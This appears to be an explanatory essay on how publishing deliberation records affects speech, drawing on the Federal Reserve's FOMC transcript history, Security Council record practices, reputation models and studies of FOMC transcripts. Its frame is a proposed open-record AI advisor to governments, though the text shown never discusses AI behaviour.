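# How publishing records of deliberation changes behavior: the Federal Open Market Committee, the UN Security Council and the case of an open-record AI advisor

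## What the Federal Reserve and the Security Council record and publish

Committees that hold public power differ in how much of their discussion they let outsiders see. Some publish every word within a day. Others publish a summary without names, hold the full text back for years, or keep no record. Economists and political scientists study these choices because people who expect outsiders to read their words may speak differently, or may move the real discussion to an unrecorded setting, a shift called displacement.

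Much of the evidence comes from two bodies. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, learned in 1993 that its staff had kept typed transcripts of its meetings for seventeen years, and then agreed to publish them. The United Nations Security Council, which has primary responsibility for international peace and security, publishes verbatim records of its public meetings but does much of its work in closed consultations. Their experience is relevant to a newer proposal for an AI advisor that several governments would jointly control, and that would publish every question and answer to all of them. Whether governments would ask it their important questions depends partly on details of record-keeping that both bodies have had to settle.

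### The committee and its three records

Up to nineteen officials take part in FOMC meetings: the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks and as many as seven governors, who work together in Washington. Only twelve vote at a time. Lindsey (2016), a former Fed official, traces the split to the Banking Act of 1935, which gave the governors seven votes and the Reserve Banks five. The president of the New York bank always holds one of the five, and the other presidents take turns holding the remaining four. Presidents without a vote still attend and speak.

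The committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, though Kevin Warsh, its chair since May 2026, has suggested cutting them to six, according to Central Banking's *Warsh called for fewer FOMC meetings in July*. The first part of a meeting covers the economic situation. Staff present the data and a forecast, and the participants give their own views of the outlook, the presidents often with reports from businesses in their regions. The second part covers policy strategy. Members discuss what to do about interest rates until the next meeting and what to signal about later moves, and then they vote.

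Each FOMC meeting now produces three documents. The first is a statement, which announces the decision immediately. Until 2000, the Fed issued a statement only when it had acted or had sharply changed its view. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC announced modifications of its disclosure procedures* (2000) extended the practice to every meeting.

The Fed's minutes summarize the discussion and now appear about three weeks after the meeting. Before January 2005 they came out only after the following meeting, as the New York Sun's *Fed's Kohn Says Added Transparency Is in the Works* reported at the time of the change. The minutes name members when recording votes but not when summarizing arguments. For example, the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1993) for 16 November record that "one member" favored a tighter policy over time, but the vote to leave policy unchanged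 was 12 to 0, so a reader could not tell who had disagreed.

Transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee meetings are nearly verbatim and name every speaker. The Fed releases them a calendar year at a time, after about five years, so remarks from a January meeting stay unpublished for nearly six years. Since 1994, staff have produced the transcripts from audio recordings soon after each meeting, and participants then check them for accuracy, as the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* (2004) explains. Staff lightly edit the wording and delete a small amount of confidential material about foreign officials and businesses. Transcripts from before 1994 are rougher. Committee members did not review them, and the recording equipment failed for part of 1988.

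### The end of the Memorandum of Discussion

From 1936 to March 1976, staff wrote a third-person account of each committee meeting that named the speakers and was more detailed than minutes. In the last decade of that period, the account was called the Memorandum of Discussion and could run past a hundred pages. The Fed released each year's memoranda five years after that year ended (Altmann 1981, *Release of unofficial memoranda of discussion for early 1976*).

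In May 1976 the committee voted to discontinue the memoranda, giving as its published reason that the benefits "did not justify their relatively high costs". Burns (1976), the chair, defended the decision that July in letters to two critics in Congress. He argued that the public had made very little use of the memoranda and that nobody except the two critics had complained in the two months since the announcement. In their place the Fed would publish a longer "policy record" within about a month of each meeting. It would arrange the arguments by subject, sparing readers a chronological account full of procedure.

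The Fed also had internal reasons for discontinuing the memoranda. A law student, David Merrill, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and a district court had ordered the Fed to release any facts in the memoranda that it could separate from the deliberation. The staff memo *Reasons for Discontinuing Memorandum of Discussion in 1976* (Bernard, 1992) quotes Burns telling the committee in April 1976 that early disclosure of such facts could damage its work and that complying had taken a tremendous amount of senior staff time. Neither letter to Congress mentioned the court order.

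The sequence of events suggests that the lawsuit mattered more than the expense. The committee first took up the matter in February 1976 to discuss the court's ruling, and a staff estimate put the memorandum's yearly cost at only $64,000 in 1977. Todd (2016), in *A Corollary of Accountability*, a history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, likewise found that Burns feared new lawsuits as long as any version of the memorandum existed. Paul Volcker, then president of the New York Fed, was willing to do without the document but worried about the accusation that "we are hiding more than we are revealing". One governor, Philip Coldwell, voted against ending the memorandum.

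The new policy record came out sooner than the memorandum, was much shorter, and left out the speakers' names. Staff wrote that "a number of members felt" one way and that others leaned another way. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977, 1979, 1981 and 1983 to restore detailed minutes. The House passed one, but none became law.

### The transcripts in the file drawers

Staff continued to tape meetings to help them write the shorter record. Burns had assured a House critic in 1975 that the Fed disposed of such materials once they had served their purpose, and most members believed this was still true. Staff had recorded over virtually all of the tapes, but they had kept unedited typed transcripts of every meeting since March 1976. According to Todd, the transcripts were in four locked file drawers near the chair's office. Todd also writes that Burns had told staff to keep them in case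 the Fed ever had to write memoranda for past meetings, and that later nobody would authorize their destruction, with the scandal over President Nixon's tapes still in mind.

Henry Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, forced the Fed to disclose its FOMC meeting transcripts, though at first he didn't know they existed. The first in a series of hearings on the Fed took place in early October 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1993) called the hearings the most concerted effort in three decades to change the central bank. Gonzalez wanted the US president to nominate the Reserve Bank presidents, and at one point proposed releasing videotapes of FOMC meetings after about two months. Leaks had weakened the Fed's case for secrecy. The Fed announced its decisions about six weeks after making them, but between 1989 and 1993 the Wall Street Journal had reported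 a third of them within a week.

Before a hearing on 19 October, Gonzalez asked the governors and presidents to describe any notes or records of meetings that they knew about. Alan Greenspan, the chair, held conference calls to prepare. On 5 October he mentioned that "raw materials" for old memoranda still existed, and nobody followed up. On 15 October he said plainly that there were unedited transcripts going back more than ten years. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, replied that these were not the rules people had been working under for some fifteen years. Silas Keehn of Chicago had to rewrite his testimony. Todd concludes that some governors had probably known for years, but that at least some of the presidents learned of the transcripts only that month.

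The callers also discussed getting rid of the transcripts. *Opening Doors at the Federal Reserve Bank* (Lutterbeck, 1994) quotes William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, as suggesting that once staff had written new memoranda, "we could destroy the material". Robert McTeer of Dallas warned on the same call against stonewalling. Gonzalez's committee had obtained notes of the call from the Cleveland Fed, and Todd judges that its later report quoted the participants out of context. But within a week the Fed's general counsel, Virgil Mattingly, had also proposed, in writing, that staff rebuild the memoranda back to 1976 and then dispense with the transcripts.

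The Federal Records Act was an obstacle to discarding the FOMC transcripts, because agencies may destroy records only on a schedule that the national archivist has approved. Mattingly and Kohn (1993), in *Public Release of Information About FOMC Meetings*, reported the National Archives' preliminary view that the transcripts were records under the Act. An archives official said, however, that the Fed might be able to discard the raw versions if edited ones kept everything of substance.

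Accounts differ on whether the Fed hid the transcripts from Congress. Lutterbeck wrote that no witness on 19 October disclosed them. But in the testimony that Todd reprints, Greenspan's opening statement mentioned an unedited transcript that staff kept under lock and key. Under questioning, though, he spoke of "rough notes" and reused tapes, so a listener could easily have missed the disclosure, as most newspapers did. The story reached front pages only a week later, when Gonzalez accused the Fed of keeping a "code of silence".

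### The five-year rule

The committee discussed the transcripts at its meeting of 16 November 1993. Members feared that early release would end free discussion, and Greenspan had predicted bland meetings at which members stated positions they had already agreed on in private. Members also thought release would be unfair to former colleagues who had spoken in confidence. But it would be difficult to refuse, because the Justice Department had just announced that it would defend an agency's decision to withhold records only if the agency could foresee harm from disclosure, and Gonzalez's committee could subpoena the transcripts.

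Committee members proposed waiting from three years to ten or more before releasing transcripts. A majority thought a five-year lag was necessary to protect deliberation, and the rest accepted it. Five years also appealed for a legal reason, because Greenspan guessed that the Justice Department would readily support it. The committee agreed unanimously to release lightly edited transcripts of past meetings after five years.

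It left open how to handle future meetings. Greenspan asked whether to switch the recorder off and advised against it, saying "this is the wrong time to turn off the tape". For more than a year, members spoke knowing that staff were making a transcript, but with no settled rule on who would read it or when. Anyone comparing their speech before and after 1993 has to decide when in that period the new regime began.

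The first old transcripts, about 350 pages from the second half of 1988, came out in March 1994, and another 600 pages followed in July. At its meeting of 31 January and 1 February 1995, the committee made its disclosure practices formal policy. The Federal Reserve's press release of 2 February, *Formal disclosure procedures of Federal Open Market Committee policy decisions* (1995), covered the prompt announcement of policy changes and the release of transcripts after five years. Alan Blinder, the vice chair, argued for the package on principle, telling colleagues that independence "carries with it a corollary of accountability". Greenspan argued more practically that Congress might write a rule if the Fed did not set its own.

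### What the Security Council publishes

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Council representatives speak for their governments, usually on instructions from their capitals, whereas FOMC members speak for themselves.

The Council's provisional rules of procedure, reprinted in Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), require it to meet in public unless it decides otherwise. The UN Secretariat produces a verbatim record of each public meeting, with the name and country of every speaker. Delegations receive it by the next working day, and the UN then publishes it. The Council can also hold a formal meeting in private, as it must when it chooses whom to recommend as Secretary-General. For a private meeting,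 it may have only one copy of the record made, which the Secretary-General keeps and the states that took part may consult. The public gets a short communiqué that typically gives the subject and attendance but not what anyone argued.

All fifteen members attend informal consultations of the whole, which are held in private and do not legally count as Council meetings. The Secretariat makes no official record. Diplomats take notes for their own governments, and the Council's president may speak to the press afterwards. These consultations have grown to take up much of the Council's working time. According to the *Handbook*, meetings and consultations together take some 680 hours a year, in addition to time spent exchanging messages, drafting and negotiating.

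### Four things that "transparency" can mean

People who call for transparency in such bodies may want meetings recorded, the records published, the speakers named or the delay before publication shortened. Both institutions have offered some of these and refused others.

| Record | What the public gets | Names with arguments? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC statement | The decision and brief reasons | No | None |
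| FOMC minutes | Summary of the discussion, and the vote | No | About three weeks |
| FOMC transcript | Near-verbatim text | Yes | Five to six years |
| Memorandum of Discussion (to March 1976) | Detailed third-person account | Yes | Five to six years |
| Security Council public meeting | Verbatim record | Yes | Days at most |
| Security Council private meeting | Short communiqué | No | None |
| Security Council informal consultations | No official record | No | Does not apply |

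Between 1976 and 1993 the FOMC recorded its meetings but did not publish the transcripts. Most speakers thought that no full text survived, so the transcripts can hardly have affected what they said. But because the transcripts existed, lawyers could sue for them and legislators could subpoena them. The Security Council's informal consultations do not carry this risk because they have no official record.

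The Federal Open Market Committee's 1976 reform cut the delay before publication from five years to about a month, but it also removed the speakers' names. The change helped investors follow the committee's thinking and made it harder for historians to learn who had argued for what.

The length of the delay was also open to bargaining. For the old transcripts, Mattingly and Kohn offered the committee raw text after ten to fifteen years, lightly edited text after three to ten, or a heavily edited third-person memorandum after perhaps three to five. They thought the delay should be longer for text closer to the spoken words. Fed officials never settled on a figure. Burns told Congress in 1977 that three years was too short to keep speakers from holding back. Coldwell accepted three in 1979, and Volcker wanted about four in 1983. When a legislator asked Governor Schultz in 1981 whether one year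 less would do, Schultz conceded this was "a judgmental question".

An open-record AI advisor would most resemble a public meeting of the Security Council, with a full record that goes to every member. Its founders would still have to decide whether to name the government that asked each question and how long to wait before publishing.

Publishing a decision is also different from publishing the discussion behind it. Leaks of its decisions embarrassed the Fed in the early 1990s, and it responded on 4 February 1994 by announcing, for the first time, a change in interest rates on the day it was made. Investors learned what the committee had decided but not who had said what. The Security Council similarly adopts resolutions in public, often after negotiating the text in private.

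Both kinds of disclosure are again in question at the Fed. In June 2026 Warsh cut the statement from 341 words to 132 and removed its hints about future interest rates (Rugaber, *Warsh's gamble*, 2026). He also set up task forces to review the Fed's practices and give advice by the end of the year. American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* lists the minutes and transcripts among their subjects. In an interview that the Miami Herald carried, Warsh complained that the tape recorder "still looms large" over meetings that should be a "family fight". The newspaper also described an idea to allow more free-flowing discussion and, in exchange, publish transcripts of the second day.

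## Why a published record can change what people say

The FOMC agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years, too late to be of much use to investors guessing where interest rates will go next. The rule therefore had little effect on how markets reacted to the meetings, but it could still change how outsiders would eventually judge the people who had spoken. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, argue that with such a long delay the main effect should come through career concerns, meaning a person's interest in what outsiders will conclude about his or her ability. For a committee member, those outsiders could be colleagues across the Federal Reserve, people in financial markets or politicians. A good reputation could lead to a better job or simply be satisfying in itself.

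Economists' many models of career concerns make conflicting predictions about how people behave when their audience can see more. People may prepare better, go along with the group, exaggerate their differences with it, or perform for supporters. The result depends largely on whether they know how able they are.

### Preparing more

Most of these models descend from one by the economist Bengt Holmström, usually cited in its 1999 version. In his model, nobody knows a manager's ability, including the manager. Output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they pay in advance a wage equal to the output they expect. A run of good results persuades them that the manager is able, so they raise the wage.

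The manager can therefore gain by working harder than employers expect. Employers understand this, so they estimate how much effort a manager in that position will put in and subtract it. The extra effort ends up fooling nobody. But a manager who slacked off would fall short of the estimate, and employers would mistake the shortfall for low ability, so the effort continues. Its level, *a*, satisfies

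g′(a) = β·h/(H + h) + β²·h/(H + 2h) + β³·h/(H + 3h) + …

The left side measures how much the manager dislikes a little more effort, which rises as effort rises. Each term on the right is the gain in one future period's wage. β, a little below 1, measures how much the manager values next period compared with this one. H is the precision of what outsiders already believe about the manager's ability, and h is the precision of a single observation of output, so noisier output means a lower h. The fraction h/(H + h) is the weight outsiders give to this period's output when they next revise their opinion. The denominators grow as more observations come in, so each observation counts for less.

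Holmström's printed formula started the sum one period too early, so it wrongly implied that effort could raise a wage the employer had already paid. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected this and found that the results were qualitatively unchanged.

For the FOMC, Hansen and colleagues interpret effort as the time a member spends studying the economy between meetings. They treat publication as a rise in h, since outsiders who can read a member's arguments see that member's work more clearly. A higher h raises every term on the right, so members should prepare more, which is called the discipline effect.

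Newcomers should respond most to publication, because outsiders know little about them and H is therefore small. Suppose β is 0.9 and h is 0.1, and a newcomer has an H of 1 while a colleague has an H of 2. The right side of the formula is then 0.53 for the newcomer and 0.32 for the colleague. If publication doubles h, these rise to 0.80 and 0.53, so the newcomer's incentive grows by 0.27 and the colleague's by 0.20. Hansen and colleagues present newcomers' stronger response as a general property of the formula, but it depends on h being small relative to H. If outsiders learned as much from one meeting's transcript as they already knew, the newcomer could respond less than the colleague. Outsiders seldom learn that much from a single meeting, so the prediction seems reasonable for the FOMC.

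Delaying publication weakens this incentive but does not remove it. If outsiders see the work only after five years and learn nothing in the meantime, each term is multiplied by a further β⁵. For someone who discounts the future by a tenth each year, about 59 percent of the original incentive remains.

### Hiding doubt

People can also protect a reputation by not standing out. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Smart managers receive real information about the investment and dumb ones receive noise, but neither manager knows which type he or she is. Employers watch both decisions and later see whether the investment paid off. The model assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and some events are unpredictable. A manager who makes the same mistake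 as the other therefore looks better than one who makes a mistake alone, so the second manager copies the first and ignores his or her own information.

Scharfstein and Stein thought herding depended on these shared mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually does not. Suppose investments succeed somewhat more often than they fail. The first manager has good news and invests, while the second has equally strong bad news. The two pieces of news cancel, leaving the original odds, which favor success. Investing is still the choice most likely to look right, so the second manager invests and nobody else hears the bad news.

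Greenspan expressed a similar worry in 1993 when he warned of bland meetings. In testimony that Hansen and colleagues quote, he was concerned that members would keep back their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". Newcomers should again be the most cautious because they have the most to prove. Hansen and colleagues cite Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), who found that stock analysts with less than three years' experience strayed less from the consensus forecast than their seniors did.

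*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between letting the public see what an expert did and letting it see how things turned out. The paper's main example is abstract, but it can be retold as a story about forecasting. Suppose a recession comes half the time and half of all advisers are able. An able adviser always detects a coming recession, but when none is coming, realizes this only half the time. A weak adviser's hunch is right half the time in either case. Advisers do not know which kind they are.

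If advisers reported their hunches honestly and the public saw both the forecast and the outcome, the public would judge them as follows:

| Forecast | Outcome | Chance that the adviser is able |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Recession | 2/3 |
| Recession | No recession | 1/2 |
| No recession | No recession | 1/2 |
| No recession | Recession | 0 |

Predicting a recession never looks worse than predicting none, and it looks much better if a recession comes. So every adviser predicts one, and the forecasts become worthless and are right half the time. If the public instead learns only whether each forecast was right, it will put the probability that an adviser is able at 3/5 after a correct forecast and 1/3 after a wrong one. Advisers then do best by reporting their real hunches, and they are right 5/8 of the time. The public also learns something about who is able.

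Conformity here means giving the answer that outsiders expect from an able person, which may differ from the chair's or the majority's. Advisers conform only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able advisers could also recognize when no recession is coming at least three times in four, everyone would report honestly even on the record, and publishing the forecasts would help the public judge the advisers.

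Prat also considers cases in which the public may never learn the outcome. Fear of being proved wrong keeps an adviser from bluffing, so publishing advice is riskier when its results are hard to see. One practical lesson is to withhold the record of a decision until its consequences are visible. Prat notes that more than thirty countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while a decision is under way. The FOMC's five-year delay therefore has an advantage besides protecting markets, since by the time anyone reads a transcript, they can tell from the economy who was right. But delay is only a partial remedy, because in the recession example every adviser still makes the same forecast even though the public always learns the outcome.

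Committee members have a further reason to hide doubt. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models members who want both to make a good decision and to look well informed, and who can share what they know before they vote. Well-informed people should mostly reach the same assessment, so an open split suggests to the public that some members are poorly informed. The committee therefore presents a united front. Concern for reputation also makes the less conventional decision more attractive, because the public assumes that a committee needs strong evidence to depart from the obvious course. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) adds that members who must publish verbatim transcripts will meet privately beforehand.

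The order of speaking matters too. In Visser and Swank's model, members speak simultaneously, so nobody can wait to hear a colleague and then agree. Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, were concerned that published records would make members reluctant to disagree, and they tested their model on FOMC transcripts. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, attribute much of the difference between the two models to timing. By their account, openness does no harm in Visser and Swank's model but can do harm when members speak in turn.

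### Exaggerating to look able

The people in these models do not know their own ability. If people know how good their information is, the prediction can reverse. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole showed this in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Oldtimers* (1996), which models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions. An able manager receives precise information and rightly reacts strongly to it. A less able one can imitate this by overreacting, so new managers exaggerate what they have learned. Later, changing course would mean admitting that their earlier judgments were poor, so the same managers become too slow to change.

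Gilat Levy applied similar reasoning to committees in 2007. In the model, members know how good their information is and vote without discussing the matter first. When outsiders see only the committee's decision, they cannot tell who voted which way. When the votes are published, members vote against the expected answer more often, because doing so can make them appear well informed, since a member with strong evidence might do the same.

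To reconcile this with the herding models, Hansen and colleagues point to a result that Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen published in 2006. Experts with no idea of their own ability lean toward what everyone already believes, while experts who know it well may exaggerate their private information to seem confident. The two tendencies can also mix. Prat found that giving the adviser some knowledge of his own ability weakened the pull toward conformity, but the main results still held.

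Officials on a rate-setting committee presumably know something about their own ability, but far from everything, so we cannot predict from theory alone whether they will tend to conform or exaggerate. Open disagreement in the transcripts should fall after publication begins if they conform and rise if they exaggerate.

### Playing to supporters

Doubts about ability matter less for someone who represents others, because constituents also want to know whether their representative is loyal. The political scientist David Stasavage modeled this problem in 2007. A representative may know things that constituents do not, for example that a compromise would serve them better than holding out. In private, the representative can act on that knowledge. In public, a compromise may look like betrayal, so even a loyal representative postures by taking the hard line that constituents expect. Public debate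 also has a benefit in the model, because it makes disloyal representatives behave as constituents wish. Fehrler and Hughes summarize the trade-off by saying that biased members have less influence but information is lost.

The motive to perform for supporters applies more to the Security Council, whose members represent governments, than to the FOMC, though a Reserve Bank president may still want to please people in the bank's region. The Council's public records also appear quickly enough for audiences at home to react while negotiations continue. A long delay would weaken the motive, because supporters would learn of the performance only after the matter was settled.

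The assumptions behind each prediction are easier to compare side by side.

| Behavior | Do people know their own ability? | Who is watching? | What does the audience see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing more | No | Employers | Output, but not effort |
| Copying an earlier decision | No | Employers | Each decision and its result |
| Giving the answer expected of an able expert | No | The person the expert works for | The expert's choice and its result |
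| Showing a united front | No | The public | The committee's decision |
| Overreacting to new information | Yes | Employers | A series of decisions |
| Casting contrarian votes | Yes | Outside evaluators | Each member's vote |
| Posturing | Loyalty matters more | Constituents | Positions taken in debate |

### A laboratory test

These motives are hard to separate in real committees because researchers cannot observe how able the members are or what they privately knew before a meeting. Fehrler and Hughes ran an experiment in which they controlled both. Participants knew their own ability and could talk before voting, two features that earlier models had not combined.

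The subjects, 132 students in Zurich, played twenty rounds in groups of two voters and one observer. A coin toss decided whether the group's jar was blue or red, and the voters had to work out which it was. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being "well informed", which meant receiving a ball that certainly matched the jar. The other voters received a ball drawn from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls matched, a hint barely better than a guess. Voters knew whether they were well informed, but their partners and the observer did not.

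Each voter first sent the other a message naming a color or declining to name one. They then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group's decision was red if both voted red and blue otherwise. The observer learned the true color and estimated the chance that a voter was well informed. Voters earned two points for every percentage point of that estimate and nothing for getting the color right, so they had good reason to care only about their reputations.

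Fehrler and Hughes varied what the observer could see. Under secrecy the observer saw only the group's decision, under "mild transparency" also how each person voted, and under full transparency the messages and chat as well. Their model predicted that voters would share everything they knew under secrecy and mild transparency. Under full transparency, it predicted that poorly informed voters would hide that their information was weak and then vote for the color they had first named, even if their partner's evidence had convinced them it was wrong. Switching would reveal that a voter was poorly informed, because a well-informed voter would never need to switch.

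| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 25.8% | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 46.1% | 15.5% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 50.7% | 15.8% | 33.3% |

When the jar was red, groups under full transparency were wrong about twice as often as groups under secrecy, because they failed to agree on red. When the jar was blue, failing to agree gave the right answer by default. Someone who feared a mistaken change more than a missed one could therefore prefer full transparency. The overall difference between secrecy and full transparency, about six points, is less certain than the difference for red jars, because each overall figure has a standard error of about three points.

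The loss of information is clearest in groups where one voter knew the answer and the other had a hint pointing the wrong way. When the jar was red, these groups never made a mistake when they worked in secret, but they were wrong 22.6 percent of the time when the observer saw their votes and 44.8 percent when the observer saw everything.

The chats help explain why. Under secrecy, 91.5 percent of voters told their partner how well informed they were, and almost all of them told the truth. Under full transparency, only 49.5 percent said anything about it. Four-fifths of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were lies. Lying worked because observers gave higher estimates to people who claimed to be well informed and lower ones to people who admitted they were not.

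Fehrler and Hughes had expected mild transparency to work like secrecy, but its error rates were close to those of full transparency. Well-informed voters named the wrong color in their first message 19.2 percent of the time. An observer who could see the votes would credit them for being right whether or not their partner was, so they lost nothing by misleading the partner and could look better by comparison. The FOMC already published votes by name before 1993, and the experiment suggests that this alone may have discouraged some candor. If so, the effect of adding transcripts would be smaller than a comparison with complete secrecy implies.

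The students were also more honest than the model predicted. The model implied that under full transparency no poorly informed voter would switch from the color they first named, but 30.8 percent did. Fehrler and Hughes think that some subjects disliked lying. Switching also hurt them little on average, because the observers were generous.

An experiment with students can show that concern for reputation is enough to make people hide weakness and withhold information, even among strangers playing for about 47 Swiss francs, but not how large the effect would be among officials. Officials care about the decision itself, may have worked together for years, and can often tell whether a colleague's claim to expertise is sound. They may also have much more at stake and more practice at guarding their words. The observer in Zurich judged the students within minutes, whereas readers of an FOMC transcript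 wait at least five years. The students also could not prepare for a round by studying, so the experiment could detect the harms of openness but not a discipline effect.

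## How speech in the Fed's rate-setting committee changed after 1993

In 1993 Greenspan warned the House Banking Committee that if the Fed published its discussions, the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage point out that he expected this even if publication were delayed by five years. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) quotes his prediction that "the tentative posing of new ideas would likely disappear" and, as its title indicates, disputes his forecast.

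Researchers can check Greenspan's forecast because staff had typed up years of meetings at which almost nobody expected publication, and many of the same people kept meeting under the same chair after they learned that outsiders would eventually read their words. If he was right, they should then have asked fewer questions, disagreed less and read more from prepared text. He warned only about losses, but some researchers have also looked for the better preparation that Holmström's model predicts.

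### Disagreeing with the chair

In those years Greenspan opened the policy discussion by proposing an interest rate, and the other participants responded. The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and coded all 1,205 responses by whether the speaker agreed with Greenspan, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. She also coded what people said about the "bias", the committee's signal about which way rates might move next.

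Members voiced disagreement more often than they voted against the chair. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, first reported that 34 percent of non-voters' responses and 28 percent of voters' responses disagreed with the proposed rate. After two other economists found an error, she corrected the figures to 19.3 and 11.8 percent, or about 15 percent overall. The dissent rate in formal votes was 7.5 percent. Meade suggested that members may have thought a small difference of opinion did not justify a formal dissent, or that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed. They may also have wanted to support the chair, who has to defend policy before Congress.

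Meade and Stasavage used these codes and found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate after 1993, even when controlling for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. They reported the same result for the bias in an earlier version of the paper.

They also ran two checks. The Fed already published votes by name, so publishing transcripts should not have affected voting, and they found no effect. Members should also have become less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, because readers could now see the inconsistency, and the results fit that prediction.

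*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compares simple counts from the same data for the four years before 1993 and the four years after. It leaves out 1993 because it is hard to determine what members knew that year.

| Voting members only | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the chair's proposal | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 |
| Voting dissents | 35 | 13 |
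| Voiced dissent, then voted with the chair | 27 | 16 |
| Meetings with three or more voiced dissents | 9 | 4 |

Voiced dissent fell from 14.8 percent of responses to 8.4 percent. These rates fit Meade's corrected figure for voters rather than her original one, which suggests that the mistake was in her table, not the underlying data.

Dissenting votes fell by 63 percent, while voiced dissents fell by 44 percent. Since votes were already public, publishing transcripts should not have caused the drop in dissenting votes. Something else was probably making the committee more agreeable in the mid-1990s, and Meade and Stasavage's conclusion depends on whether their controls separated that influence from the effect of publication. In their second check, fewer members argued one way and voted the other, but only because fewer voiced dissent at all. Among those who did, the share who then voted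 with Greenspan was 56 percent before 1993 and 59 percent after.

Swank and colleagues looked at whether an easier economy after 1993 had left the committee less to argue about, and found signs of the opposite. By their count, the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. They also compared the actual interest rate with the range given by several Taylor rules, which are formulas for setting the rate from inflation and various measures of the gap between the economy's output and its capacity. The rate fell outside the range in twelve quarters after 1993 and seven before. These results make it unlikely that policy had become routine, though departures from a formula are a rough guide to how much reasonable people would have disagreed, and the earlier period included a recession.

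### Turning transcripts into data

A code for agreement or disagreement misses most of what happens in a meeting. Hansen and colleagues analyzed the text itself. They began with all 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired between August 1987 and January 2006, about 5.5 million words, and kept the economic and policy discussions. Members prepare their views on the economy for weeks, but in the policy discussion they have to react to a position the chair has just laid out. Better preparation should therefore show up mainly in the economic discussion, and reluctance to disagree mainly in the policy discussion.

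To measure the effect of publication, the study narrows its sample to the four years on either side of November 1993, when the committee held its first meeting at which every member knew about the transcripts. The main sample includes only the 19 members serving at that time, so that the arrival of new members doesn't look like a change in behavior. It still covers 920 of the 1,220 cases of a member attending a meeting.

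Some of their measures count words, statements, questions and numerals, where a statement is one turn at speaking, however short. To measure the content of speech, they used a topic model, a program that sorts text by subject without a preset list of subjects. It groups words that tend to appear in the same statements into topics and gives every word a weight in each topic, so "growth" can belong both to a topic about output and to one about wages. The program then represents each speaker's remarks as a mixture of topics, such as a third inflation, a fifth trade and small shares of other topics.

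Hansen and colleagues set the number of topics at 40. Most were easy to recognize as subjects such as inflation, trade and commodity prices, although the researchers chose the labels themselves and did not use them in the calculations. As a check, they compared attention to the fiscal topic with an index of economic policy uncertainty that other economists had built from newspaper articles, and the two moved together.

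Only some topics reveal what a member wants to do about interest rates. Reserve Bank presidents, for example, report on their regions at every meeting, whatever their views. Hansen and colleagues identified the revealing topics by using Meade's codes to find which ones best predicted that a speaker would disagree with Greenspan. They found twelve for the economic discussion and ten for the policy discussion.

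They then calculated how far each member concentrated on a few of these topics and how closely the member's mixture of topics matched the committee's average. For the policy discussion, they also estimated how likely someone with that mixture was to agree with the chair. Very short remarks contained too few words for the program to estimate the mixture well. Nearly all of them were phrases such as "I support your recommendation", so the researchers gave the speaker Greenspan's mixture.

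### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Their simplest test compared each member's speech before and after November 1993. It allowed for recessions, policy uncertainty, the length of the meeting and the number of committee members with doctorates. The changes below are percentages of the average before November 1993.

| Per member, per meeting | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
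| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Statements | −10.0% (not significant) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (not significant) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Before 1993 a member made about 6.3 statements in the average policy discussion, and afterwards about one fewer. Members also used more words, so the average statement grew by roughly half. Members seem to have started taking turns giving speeches instead of interrupting and questioning each other. Meade and Stasavage noted that "off the cuff" remarks were frequent before 1993 and that prepared statements increased afterwards, so Greenspan's forecast about the form of the meetings was largely right.

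The topic measures support him less clearly. The estimated likelihood of agreeing with Greenspan fell by 1.3 percent after 1993, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. By one of three measures of similarity, members' choice of topics in the policy discussion moved apart by 8.8 percent, and the other two showed no clear change. These results therefore don't show the general fall in dissent that Meade and Stasavage found. One reason may be that the topic measure infers disagreement from the subjects a person raises, and people can oppose a proposal while talking about the same subjects as its supporters. The 19-member sample also leaves out everyone who joined later.

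Members cited more numbers after 1993, but the share of speech on the two topics about data and staff figures hardly changed in either part of the meeting. They were putting more figures into what they said about other topics.

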